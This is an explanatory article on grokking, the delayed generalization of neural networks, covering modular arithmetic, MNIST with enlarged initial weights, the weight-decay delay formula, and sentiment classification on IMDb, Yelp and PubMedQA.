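# Grokking on natural datasets: images, text and molecules

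## What grokking is and what would count as seeing it in natural data

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly, keeps getting other examples of the same kind wrong for a long time, and then starts to get those right too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) named the pattern and described it in small networks learning tables of arithmetic, which are generated by a rule. Other researchers have since looked for it in natural datasets, which people collect from the world, such as images, text or molecules. Several report success, but it is hard to tell whether they found the same thing. The word has no strict definition, and a network that has only fitted its training images does much better on new examples than one that has only fitted part of an addition table.

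### Fitting, testing and the size of the weights

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a score for each possible answer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, a program computes the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct answers, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. In many grokking experiments, every step uses the whole training set, so each step is one epoch.

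The examples used to compute the loss make up the training set. Researchers hold out other examples as a test set (some papers say validation set), which has no influence on the weights. Accuracy is the share of examples for which the network gives the correct answer the highest score. A network with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy has overfitted, meaning that it reproduces the answers it saw without having found what connects them. The usual advice is to stop training when test performance stops improving. But Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that, because of grokking, stopping early may mean missing a better solution.

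Loss and accuracy can change at different times. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows both for a single run on modular addition. Training accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was near 0.06, and the training loss then kept falling towards zero. The test loss changed from the start, but test accuracy stayed at zero until 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when it rose as the test loss also fell below 0.06.

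Almost every account of grokking also mentions the weight norm and weight decay. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, would have a norm of 5. Software libraries have a standard recipe for choosing the random starting weights, and the initialization scale α is the factor by which an experimenter multiplies them, so α = 2 doubles the starting norm. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the common version, the fraction removed is the learning rate times the decay setting, so a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1 take 0.1% off each weight per step. At that rate, a weight with no gradient from the loss would halve in about 700 steps.

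### The discovery in modular arithmetic

To add two numbers modulo 113, you add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on a random 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They trained it for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

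Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. Random guessing is right 1 time in 113, or just under 1%, so a network in this state has learned almost nothing that carries over to new sums. Test accuracy climbed only after about 10,000 epochs, eventually reaching nearly 100%. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) repeated this set-up and plotted the weight norm alongside accuracy. The norm rose, peaked while the network was overfitted, and then fell below its starting value as the network generalized.

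The original example was more extreme. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but the network showed very little generalization before step 100,000, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. They turned off weight decay for this run to show how late generalization can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most alternatives.

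The time to generalize also depended heavily on the size of the training set. On a table of permutations, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some tables, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed to do so even when trained on 95% of the entries.

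The length of the delay depends largely on the settings. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied network width, data, learning rate and weight decay on two such tables, one of them addition modulo 113. Of the 356 completed runs, 297 generalized, with delays ranging from 100 to more than 100,000 steps.

### Why images and text are a different case

Power and colleagues noted at the outset that the gap between training and test performance was much larger on their tables than on natural data. This is partly because the arithmetic experiments represent each number as an arbitrary symbol, so 57 and 58 have no more in common than 57 and 3. Until the network has learned how the symbols relate, getting one sum right doesn't help it with the next.

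Two handwritten sevens share many of their dark pixels, and a crude comparison with stored examples is enough to identify most digits in MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. *Omnigrok*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that the quality of a network's internal representation of its input determines whether test accuracy on MNIST is 95% or 100%, whereas in arithmetic it determines whether the network guesses at random or reaches 100%. An overfitted digit classifier may therefore have only a few percentage points left to gain, and a late gain that small is easy to miss.

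Liu and colleagues tested whether raw pixels are already close to what a classifier needs by blending each image with an ideal input in which every pixel equals the label, so that a picture of a 2 becomes a grid of 2s. Moving from the raw image to the ideal input barely changed the training loss or the test loss. On a toy addition task, moving from random number codes to ordered ones also barely changed the training loss, but it strongly changed the test loss. This is good evidence that raw pixels are already close to what a classifier needs, at least with all 60,000 images. With fewer images and larger weights, Liu and colleagues found higher test error, which leaves more room for delayed generalization.

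Most of the natural-data cases came about this way. Jeffares and van der Schaar object that such delays are synthetic because they depend on greatly inflated starting weights. The studies they knew of that didn't inflate the weights reported ordinary generalization. Their objection is fair about how often grokking will occur without being induced, but it doesn't settle what happens inside a network once it has been.

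Grokking is also hard to identify in natural data because small improvements in test accuracy are common late in training, and nobody called them grokking before 2022. A rise from 1% to 100% needs its own name, but a rise from 86% to 96% might be either a weaker case of grokking or ordinary gradual improvement.

### How the threshold and the time axis set the delay

Jeffares and van der Schaar list three features that make researchers more willing to call something grokking: a longer delay before test performance improves, training performance that is near perfect rather than just on a plateau, and a more abrupt improvement. None of these has an agreed cut-off. In practice, people measure the delay by picking a training threshold and a test threshold and counting the steps between reaching each one.

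Take an invented run on digits:

| Step | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 70% | 92% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 65% | 82% | 86% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% |

Training accuracy passes 99% at step 1,000. Test accuracy reaches 85% at the same recorded step, so a test threshold of 85% gives no delay. A threshold of 90% gives a delay of 9,000 steps, and a threshold of 95% gives 99,000. Test accuracy never reaches 99% during the run.

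Published criteria would disagree about this run in the same way. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, count a run as grokking when training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, at least 1,000 steps apart. The invented run qualifies, with a delay of 9,700 steps. Kataria's thresholds, 99% for training and 95% for test, give a delay of 99,000 steps. Power and colleagues timed generalization at 99% test accuracy, which the run does not reach. The 90% rule also excludes the most famous case, the division run, which needed more than 100,000 steps and so would count as memorization. Under the same rule, a run with a delay of 100 steps, which Kataria counts as grokking, would be ordinary learning because the delay is too short.

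On arithmetic, the choice of threshold usually matters little, because the late rise in test accuracy is so steep that any threshold on it gives a similar answer. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) raised their test accuracy threshold from 80% to 95% on modular addition, and the weight norm when the model crossed it changed by less than 2%. If the rise on natural data is shallow, the answer can depend more on the threshold.

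A logarithmic time axis can make a long delay look short. Plots of grokking often use one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that this is because the delay can span orders of magnitude. On such an axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Suppose one network fits its training set at step 100 and generalizes at step 1,000, while another fits at step 50,000 and generalizes at step 60,000. The delays are 900 and 10,000 steps, but on a logarithmic plot the first gap is more than twelve times as wide as the second, so a reader could easily overlook the longer delay. Kumar and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their own plots, where a small gap near the right edge amounts to several thousand epochs.

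Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) prefer the ratio in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*. They define a relative gap as the generalization time divided by the fitting time, minus one, which is 9 for the early network and 0.2 for the late one. Both measures are valid, since the number of steps shows how much computing the delay takes and the ratio shows how long it is relative to the fitting time.

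A logarithmic axis can also make a slow climb look abrupt. On a plot of steps 1 to 100,000, an improvement spread evenly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 fills nine tenths of a linear axis but only the last fifth of a logarithmic one.

### Three senses in which two cases can be alike

The weakest claim is that two runs have the *same curve*, meaning that training accuracy saturates and test accuracy follows much later. The curve alone gives little indication of why this happens. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced it with a purely linear model that learns to copy another linear model from random inputs. They counted an answer as correct once its error fell below a cut-off. The test loss shrinks somewhat more slowly than the training loss, so it crosses the cut-off later, and accuracy rises sharply near that point. The late jump in test accuracy therefore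 involves no shift from memorizing to understanding. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) likewise finds, in a simple solvable model, that different factors can yield "superficially similar learning curves through distinct mechanisms".

Here, two cases have the *same cause* if the same interventions shorten, lengthen or remove the delay in both. Several such interventions are known for modular arithmetic. In Kataria's runs, doubling the share of the table in the training set cut the time to generalize about fourfold, and raising weight decay from 0.1 to 3 cut the delay by more than a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues, in *Omnigrok*, almost eliminated the delay by starting a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and holding the norm there. Truong and colleagues fixed the norm of a simpler network at a series of values and found that the time to generalize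 grew exponentially with the norm. By their fit, raising the fixed norm by a tenth of the level at which the network would normally generalize roughly doubles the time to generalize.

A match on one of these interventions is weak evidence, since weight decay and extra data affect nearly everything a network does. Evidence would be much stronger if several of them affected training on a natural dataset in the same direction as in arithmetic, and by similar factors. Even for arithmetic, though, it isn't settled which interventions belong on the list. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, and Kumar and colleagues report a modular arithmetic run in which the norm rises throughout. They attribute the delay to a late switch from nearly fixed internal features to changing ones.

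To support the strongest claim, the *same internal change*, someone has to look inside the network. Nanda and colleagues did so for addition modulo 113 and found that a circuit for computing the sums formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test performance hardly changed. A matching curve does not guarantee the same internal change. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes transformers that answer questions combining two facts, such as where a book's author was born. One training recipe gave a curve that fits the usual description of grokking, but the network did not reach its answers by first retrieving the linking fact (the author, in this example), and what it had learned transferred less well to new knowledge.

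This test is harder to set up for images and text. Addition has an exact rule, so researchers knew what a correct circuit would have to compute, but nobody has such a rule for telling a 4 from a 9. Researchers therefore have to choose a broader measure of the network's internal features and check whether it shifts before test accuracy does. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends much the same for grokking in general, because when only test accuracy changes, the transition may be a property of the benchmark.

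## Handwritten digits with enlarged initial weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on MNIST by removing most of the training images and making the initial weights much larger. Under ordinary training, a network gets better at recognizing new digits about as fast as it fits the training digits. With these changes, it fitted the training images quickly but learned to recognize new ones only much later. The researchers attributed the delay to the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights, and used this to derive how long the delay should last.

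### The recipe

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the 60,000 in the training set. Their network takes an image's 784 pixel values as input and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. It has three layers of weights, with 200 units in each hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network has about 199,000 adjustable parameters, or roughly 200 for each training image, so it can easily overfit.

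The loss was the mean squared error between the scores and their targets, which were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Training used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient and applies weight decay separately. The learning rate was 0.001 and each batch had 200 images, so one epoch took five steps.

Liu and colleagues started with the default weights from the software library PyTorch. It draws each weight at random from a range that narrows as the number of inputs grows. For the first layer here, the range is −1/28 to 1/28. They then multiplied every weight by a factor α greater than 1. In their sweep over weight decay, α was 9, which raised the network's weight norm from about 12 to about 105.

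The enlargement has a much bigger effect on the scores. In an online discussion of the paper, *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, one commenter noted that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by α multiplies its output by α once for every layer. (This is exact only if the network has no added constants.) With three layers and α = 9, the factor is 729, so a starting score of 0.03 would become about 22, while the targets are only 0 and 1. Training pulls the scores for the 1,000 training images back to their targets, but other images can keep large and nearly random scores, which is a plausible reason why test accuracy starts out so poor.

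### What the network achieved, and the 60% threshold

With these settings the network soon fitted the training set, but test accuracy improved much later. Liu and colleagues liken the curve to the stereotypical one from arithmetic. They plot the final test accuracy but don't state it in the text. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, a later paper on how rounding errors affect grokking, describes test accuracy as rising from chance level (about 10% for ten digits) to nearly the training accuracy.

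Three of the same researchers and other colleagues had already reported such a run in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, which first appeared in May 2022. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of network, loss and optimizer, and again used 1,000 images, though they counted the full training set as 50,000. They chose large starting weights because earlier studies had found that networks with such weights fit their data easily but generalize poorly.

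They also trained a grid of networks with different weight decays and last-layer learning rates, and sorted them by outcome. They counted a run as generalizing if its test accuracy reached 60%, instead of what they describe as a 95% threshold. (The threshold in their table of definitions for the arithmetic runs is 90%.) They presumably chose a lower threshold because few networks trained on 1,000 images would have reached the higher one. A network at 60% does far better than chance but still misreads two digits in five. The threshold therefore marks when a network recovers from near-random guessing, so a delay measured with it is not comparable with one measured at 95% on an arithmetic table.

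### Training and test loss at a fixed weight norm

Any set of weights has a norm and a direction. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the norm and leaves the direction alone. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues hold the norm at a chosen value w, search for the direction with the lowest training loss, and record both losses there. If θ stands for all the weights together, and θ* for the best weights found at norm w, the reduced losses are:

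reduced training loss(w) = training loss(θ*)

reduced test loss(w) = test loss(θ*)

where θ* minimizes the training loss among all θ with norm w.

The search does not use the test loss. It repeatedly takes an ordinary training step and then rescales the weights to norm w.

At small w, the reduced training loss is high because the weights are too small to produce scores near 1. It falls as w grows, and beyond a critical norm, wc, it stays near zero. In principle it cannot rise again, since one can always increase the norm by adding weights that have no effect on the output. The curve of loss against w is therefore shaped like an L.

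The reduced test loss is also high at small w, because a network that can't fit the training images can't classify new ones either. It is high again at large w, where many different sets of weights fit the 1,000 training images but most fail on new ones, and the optimizer stops at a set close to where it started. In a band around wc between these extremes, called the "Goldilocks zone", solutions that fit the training images also tend to generalize. The test curve is therefore U-shaped, and its mismatch with the L-shaped training curve gives the LU mechanism its name.

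The commenter Razied, in *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, doubted the idea of an optimal norm. Multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by some number β and dividing those of the next layer by β changes the norm but not the output. A network that generalizes therefore has equivalents at every larger norm that generalize equally well. One of the paper's authors agreed and suggested framing the claim in terms of density, with generalizing solutions existing at a large norm but being rare among all the solutions that fit the training data.

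Where the training loss can reach zero, many directions tie for the minimum, and the definition does not specify which of them to use for the test loss, so the choice depends on the optimizer. The right arm of the U therefore reflects what a particular training procedure tends to find at a large norm, and a different procedure might find something else. Liu and colleagues call the U-shape common in practice rather than provably universal.

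The first test of the mechanism was an artificial task in which a small network (the student) learns to copy another (the teacher) from 100 random inputs. The teacher had standard weights. The student's reduced training loss fell until α reached about 1 and then stayed near zero, while its reduced test loss was lowest near α = 1. Students that started at α = 0.5 generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. At α = 2, a student without weight decay never generalized, one with a weight decay of 0.03 generalized late, and one with a weight decay of 1 generalized sooner. The number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the number to 95% training accuracy did not depend on it. The L shape of the training loss and the U shape of the test loss also appeared on MNIST, most clearly with small training sets.

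### How long the delay should last

Suppose a network starts at a norm w0 well above wc. It fits the training images by moving to a nearby solution, which barely changes the norm. The gradient of the training loss is then close to zero, and weight decay is almost the only thing still changing the weights. With AdamW, each step removes a fraction ηγ of every weight, where η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay. After t steps the norm is

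w(t) = w0 × (1 − ηγ)^t ≈ w0 × e^(−ηγt)

Setting w(t) equal to wc and solving for t gives the predicted delay:

t ≈ ln(w0/wc) / (ηγ)

The basic version of this formula in *Omnigrok* has only γ in the denominator, so its unit of time includes the learning rate. Liu and colleagues add the learning rate to the formula later in the paper, when they discuss arithmetic. The formula needs this term to give a number of AdamW steps.

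For the digits, take wc to be the norm of the standard starting weights, so that w0/wc is simply α. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the norm, and the delay should be 2.2/0.0001, or about 22,000 steps. That is 4,400 passes through the 1,000 images. With a weight decay of 1, it should be about 2,200 steps. The same calculation for other settings gives:

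| Weight decay | α = 2 | α = 9 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69,000 steps | 220,000 steps | 461,000 steps |
| 0.1 | 6,900 steps | 22,000 steps | 46,000 steps |
| 1 | 690 steps | 2,200 steps | 4,600 steps |

The delay depends far more on weight decay than on α. Raising α from 9 to 100 only about doubles the delay, whereas cutting weight decay to a tenth makes it ten times as long. The delay also depends only weakly on wc. If wc were twice the standard norm, the delay would be about 15,000 steps instead of 22,000, and if it were half the norm, about 29,000.

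The formula also explains why ordinary training on digits doesn't produce grokking. At α = 1 the network's initial weight norm is no higher than wc, so it doesn't need to fall. Modular arithmetic does show grokking at α = 1, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the critical norm depending on the network's internal representation in that task. The predicted delay is infinite without weight decay, but far too much weight decay makes the weights collapse towards zero.

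### The sweep over weight decay

To test the prediction on digits, Liu and colleagues trained networks at α = 9 on 1,000 images with a range of weight decays, and counted the steps each needed to reach a given test accuracy. The number of steps was inversely proportional to weight decay between roughly 0.1 and 1.0, as predicted, but not outside that range. Very high weight decay appeared to interfere with optimization. At very low weight decay, the networks generalized sooner than predicted, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to implicit regularization, a tendency of training to favor better-behaved solutions even when the loss has no term that favors them. In modular addition, the same law held over about two orders of magnitude.

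*Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024), a replication with different settings, also departs from the formula at low weight decay. It reports delayed generalization on MNIST with α = 8 and a weight decay of 0.01 in runs of only 100,000 steps, whereas the formula gives about 208,000. The comparison is loose because the paper names Adam as the optimizer. Plain Adam usually adds weight decay to the gradient and then rescales the result, so the weights need not shrink by ηγ per step. Fan and colleagues also found that the weight norm followed nearly the same curve in networks that generalized quite differently, which is one of several challenges to the norm as an explanation.

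The rate of shrinkage is uncertain even with AdamW. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay of the same form for arithmetic tasks, the logarithm of a norm ratio divided by a contraction rate, and reports a measured rate of about 1.41 times ηγ. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports only 0.24 times ηγ on similar tasks. If those factors carried over to the digits, the 22,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 would become about 16,000 or about 92,000. The sweep is therefore a better test of the proportionality than of the absolute number of steps.

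A simpler model helps show why the total norm might not shrink at the textbook rate, ηγ. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solved the late phase of training exactly for linear models. Some combinations of weights don't affect the predictions for the training examples, so only weight decay changes them, and their slow decline alone produces the slow late fall in test error. The training loss limits changes to the other combinations. The total norm includes both kinds, so it could well shrink more slowly than ηγ, but this would not explain a norm that shrinks faster.

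*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large starting weights and small weight decay lead to a sharp late transition in nonlinear networks. The network first reaches the solution that a model with fixed features would find, and much later moves to one that satisfies the mathematical conditions for the smallest norm or the widest margin between classes. The proof covers homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In the paper's experiments on modular addition, a larger α or a smaller weight decay delayed the rise in test accuracy, consistent with the formula.

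The grid of runs in *Towards Understanding Grokking* also fits the formula reasonably well. Networks with high weight decay and a high last-layer learning rate failed to fit even the training images, and those with slightly lower settings generalized promptly. With both settings lower still, networks generalized late, and at the lowest settings they memorized the training images without generalizing. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues had explained their toy arithmetic results as a competition between the internal representation and the layers that use it, with memorization favored when those layers learned quickly. On the digits, however, memorization occurred when the last layer learned slowly. Slow weight shrinkage is the more natural explanation, since a low learning rate also slows weight decay in AdamW.

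The inverse law is good evidence that weight decay controlled the speed of grokking on digits within a tenfold range of settings. It is weaker evidence that the norm had to fall to a particular value, because other processes have the same timescale. Liu and colleagues note that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari had found in 2020, in work not about grokking, that the number of steps to the best test performance varies inversely with the strength of this kind of penalty. Kumar and colleagues, who hold that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking, obtain the same dependence from the time a network takes to start changing its features.

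### Fewer images, longer delays

Liu and colleagues also mapped the reduced errors (one minus accuracy) against both the weight norm and the number of training images. With standard weights, training and test error were both low. Raising the norm with the number of images fixed increased only the test error, and adding images at the raised norm lowered it again. More data widens the Goldilocks zone, so a network with the same oversized weights starts closer to the zone or inside it.

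The contours of equal test error on this map are thumb-shaped, and the tip of each one marks the smallest training set with which the network can reach that error at any norm. The time to generalize grew rapidly as the training set shrank towards a critical size, as Liu and colleagues had found in their earlier runs on digits. Generalization also took longer with less data on the arithmetic tables of Power and colleagues, but neither MNIST paper gives a rate to compare with theirs.

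The delay formula does not obviously predict such rapid growth. At a weight decay of 0.1, halving the norm that the network has to reach adds only about 6,900 steps. For the delay to grow this fast, the edge of the zone must fall steeply near the critical size, or something besides uniform shrinkage must slow the network down. In *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, the author who joined the discussion said that the gap between training and test performance at large α often appears only with a reduced training set, but did not yet understand why.

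### The authors' reservations and a second loss function

Liu and colleagues describe their set-up on natural datasets as slightly non-standard, the enlarged weights as a bit artificial, and the grokking effect as relatively weak. They concede that the experiment leaves open why arithmetic shows grokking with standard weights while digits do not. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) go further and classify the MNIST case as spurious.

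One reviewer suspected that the squared error was responsible for the result. Most image classifiers use cross-entropy, a loss that converts the scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. The L and U shapes still appeared, but the Goldilocks zone was broader, so they had to raise α to 100. They also cut the training set to 200 images, or about 20 per digit.

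Test accuracy rose to between 30 and 40% early on and stayed there for a long time before climbing to about 75%, while training accuracy remained at 100%. They admit that this is less clean than the result with squared error, since the plateau is well above chance, but think it fair to call it grokking because of the late improvement. The gain is 35 to 45 percentage points, compared with nearly 100 in modular addition, and required a far more extreme starting point. In a three-layer ReLU network, scaling the initial weights by α = 100 multiplies the output by about a million.

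Scores that large cause a numerical problem. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that, with cross-entropy and no weight decay, the enlarged weights lead to significant rounding errors on MNIST, which prevent grokking until weight decay reduces them. When one score is much larger than the others, the computer can round the loss to exactly zero, and the gradient vanishes. With cross-entropy, weight decay may therefore end the delay partly by bringing the scores back into a range where the network can learn, so this run is a poor test of whether the norm itself determines when a network generalizes.

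## Sentiment classification of written reviews

Liu and colleagues also used few examples and enlarged weights to train a network to classify film reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the dataset has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, and each set is half positive and half negative, so a network that guesses is right 50% of the time. Memorized examples probably help less here than with digits, since a positive and a negative review can share most of their words.

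### A small network and 1,000 film reviews

Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a set of internal numbers that carry information forward. They used 1,000 reviews for training and kept only the 1,000 most frequent words. They multiplied the starting weights by α = 6 and set weight decay to 1.

The LSTM fitted its training reviews within about 100 steps, and its test accuracy began to rise near step 1,000. Liu and colleagues call this a weak sign of grokking. The delay was about tenfold, whereas in the division run by Power and colleagues, test accuracy took about a thousand times as long as training accuracy to get close to 100%.

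Liu and colleagues' LU mechanism may explain why grokking is hard to produce on reviews. The mechanism requires weight norms at which the training loss is low but the test loss is still high. With the full dataset, they found that both losses followed similar U-shaped curves as the norm grew. A network with very large weights therefore did badly on the training reviews too, and they found no starting norm from which it would fit those reviews first and generalize much later. The training loss probably rises at large norms because the optimizer fails, since a larger norm need not harm the fit.

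The delay formula used for the digits, ln(α)/(ηγ), gives about 1,800 steps for these settings if the learning rate is 0.001, as it was for the digits. It gives about 6,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003, which *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used when rerunning this experiment. Accuracy began rising sooner than either estimate, but the formula estimates when the norm returns to its standard value, and accuracy could start improving before then.

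Liu and colleagues compared this run with one that used standard starting weights (α = 1) and no weight decay. The comparison changes both settings at once. By their own theory, smaller starting weights should remove the delay, while switching off weight decay should prolong any delay that remains. A run with α = 6 and no weight decay, or one with α = 1 and a weight decay of 1, would have separated the two effects.

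Lee and colleagues reran the experiment to test a method for speeding up grokking, which adds an amplified running average of past gradients to each new one. Their ordinary run reached a best validation accuracy of 84%, and the accelerated run reached 90%. Stronger weight decay may account for some of the gain, because the commands published with their code set weight decay to 10 for the accelerated run and leave it at the program's default for the ordinary one. They used 750 reviews for training and 250 for validation, so the six-point difference amounts to 15 reviews.

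### A transformer on a larger set of reviews

A later experiment produced a much longer delay with far more data. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on 21,072 IMDb reviews and tested it on another 7,025, as reported in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. They call this the full dataset, though it is a little over half of the 50,000 reviews, apparently because they dropped texts longer than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The vocabulary had about 30,000 entries.

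Zhu and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by α = 10 and used a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 reviews. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. They present tuning both α and weight decay as a departure from Liu and colleagues, who they say only rescaled the weights. However, the earlier run on film reviews had also combined the two.

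Training accuracy reached about 100% by step 20,000, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. Test accuracy jumped after about 350,000 steps, or more than 2,000 passes through the reviews. Zhu and colleagues give its new level as 87% in one place and as 85% or about 80% in others.

Weaker weight decay would explain most of the difference from the LSTM's 1,000 steps. Cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.01 should make the wait 100 times as long, and the formula gives about 230,000 steps for the transformer. That is a fairly close match, given that Liu and colleagues tested the formula on digits with a different kind of network. In further runs, Zhu and colleagues found that more weight decay sped up convergence and a larger α slowed it down, as on the digits.

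Much as in modular addition, the weight norm fell at first, rose while the network memorized the reviews, and then declined under weight decay until test accuracy jumped. Anything that changed steadily over those 330,000 steps would show the same association, so this pattern doesn't establish that the falling norm caused the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues say that they needed extensive experimentation to find suitable values of α and weight decay, and that unsuitable combinations may produce no grokking.

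### How the delay changed with data and model size

Zhu and colleagues mainly studied how much data a network needs before it generalizes. They define the critical data size as the smallest number of training examples with which average test accuracy reaches ε, the level at which it eventually settles. They expect a network trained on far fewer examples only to memorize, one trained on about that many to generalize late, and one trained on far more to fit the training data and generalize at the same time.

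Modular addition fits this description well. With 1,000 or 1,500 training examples, their network stayed below 50% test accuracy. At the critical size, it fitted the training set within 500 steps and generalized perfectly after about 3,500. With more data, the time to generalize fell to about 500 steps, and the delay nearly disappeared.

The film reviews only partly fit the idea of a critical data size. Test accuracy reached about 67% with small fractions of the data and rose gradually to about 80% as Zhu and colleagues added reviews. The number of steps needed to generalize peaked at one data size, which they take to be the critical one. Beyond it, generalization still took around 400,000 steps, while the time to memorize grew with the number of reviews. The delay between memorizing and generalizing therefore shrank somewhat but never came close to disappearing. This is roughly what one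 would expect if weight decay determined how long generalization took, because a given rate of decay takes the same number of steps to shrink the weights regardless of the number of reviews.

The gradual climb from 67% to 80% also makes the critical size less definite than in arithmetic, since a slightly different ε would change it. Zhu and colleagues call their hypothesis informal because one has to know the network's best performance in advance. They acknowledge that the transition is smoother on reviews and suggest that language needs messier internal representations than addition does.

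Zhu and colleagues varied the transformer's hidden size (the number of values it uses to represent each token) from 16 to 256, and trained each version on fractions of the reviews from 10% to 100%. Larger networks needed a larger share of the data to exceed 80% test accuracy, and average accuracy across all the fractions fell as hidden size grew. Networks with two, four and six layers showed the same pattern. These experiments compared accuracy, so they don't show how the length of the delay depends on model size. They are also weak evidence about ordinary training, where larger models usually do better. Zhu and colleagues attribute the reversal to their restricted set-up, with its single task and weak regularization.

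### Business reviews and medical questions

The second dataset consists of business reviews from Yelp, with 352,232 for training and 117,411 for testing, again labeled positive or negative. When trained on the full training set, the transformer fitted the data and generalized at about the same time, even with the enlarged weights. Zhu and colleagues produced delayed generalization by cutting the training set to 10% of its size, or about 35,000 reviews.

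That reduced set is still larger than their whole IMDb training set, which also produced a delay, so there is no single number of reviews above which grokking disappears. Removing 90% of the Yelp data lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so most of the reviews were evidently redundant for this task. Zhu and colleagues concede that the pattern they were looking for is less pronounced on Yelp. Even so, the Yelp results, unlike the IMDb results, include a case in which adding natural text removed the delay.

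Zhu and colleagues' last case is a classification task built from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, with 6,500 training examples and 650 test examples. They call it instruction tuning, which normally means training an existing language model to follow written instructions, but they trained a new one-layer transformer with the same settings as for IMDb. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether large pretrained models grok during instruction tuning. As they added data, the network went from generalizing slowly to generalizing quickly, so the effect of data size also appears outside review classification. But training accuracy fluctuated, so it is hard to tell when the network had fitted its examples and how long any delay in generalization lasted.

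### What a delay means when guessing is right half the time

Chance accuracy in a two-class task is 50%, so a final accuracy of 87% is 74% of the way from chance to perfect, and 80% is 60% of the way. Liu and colleagues used a 60% threshold for ten digits, where chance is 10%. That threshold is 56% of the way from chance to perfect, which makes it about as demanding as 78% on reviews. None of the runs on film reviews described here would meet the 95% threshold common in arithmetic experiments.

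Zhu and colleagues list the test set of the original LSTM experiment as 250 reviews. Guessing on 250 reviews gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so accuracy must reach roughly 56% to be clearly above chance. This makes it hard to tell when a slow rise begins. With 7,025 test reviews, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the jump in the transformer run is far too large to be noise.

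A network with an accuracy of about 50% may still have learned something about sentiment. Suppose its score for each review is the sum of a useful part, which always pushes towards the right answer with strength 1, and a random part with a standard deviation of 10. The network would be right only 54% of the time. If weight decay shrank the random part to a standard deviation of 1 and left the useful part unchanged, accuracy would rise to 84%. Similarly, in the solvable model of Gning and Dohmatob, leftover contributions from irrelevant features can keep test accuracy below a chosen level, temporarily or permanently, even after the weight on the relevant feature is nearly right.

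Enlarged starting weights very plausibly add a large random part to the network's output. The late jump on IMDb may therefore mark when this random part stopped obscuring what the network already knew about sentiment, rather than when the network learned it. Test accuracy can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Language models trained on web text

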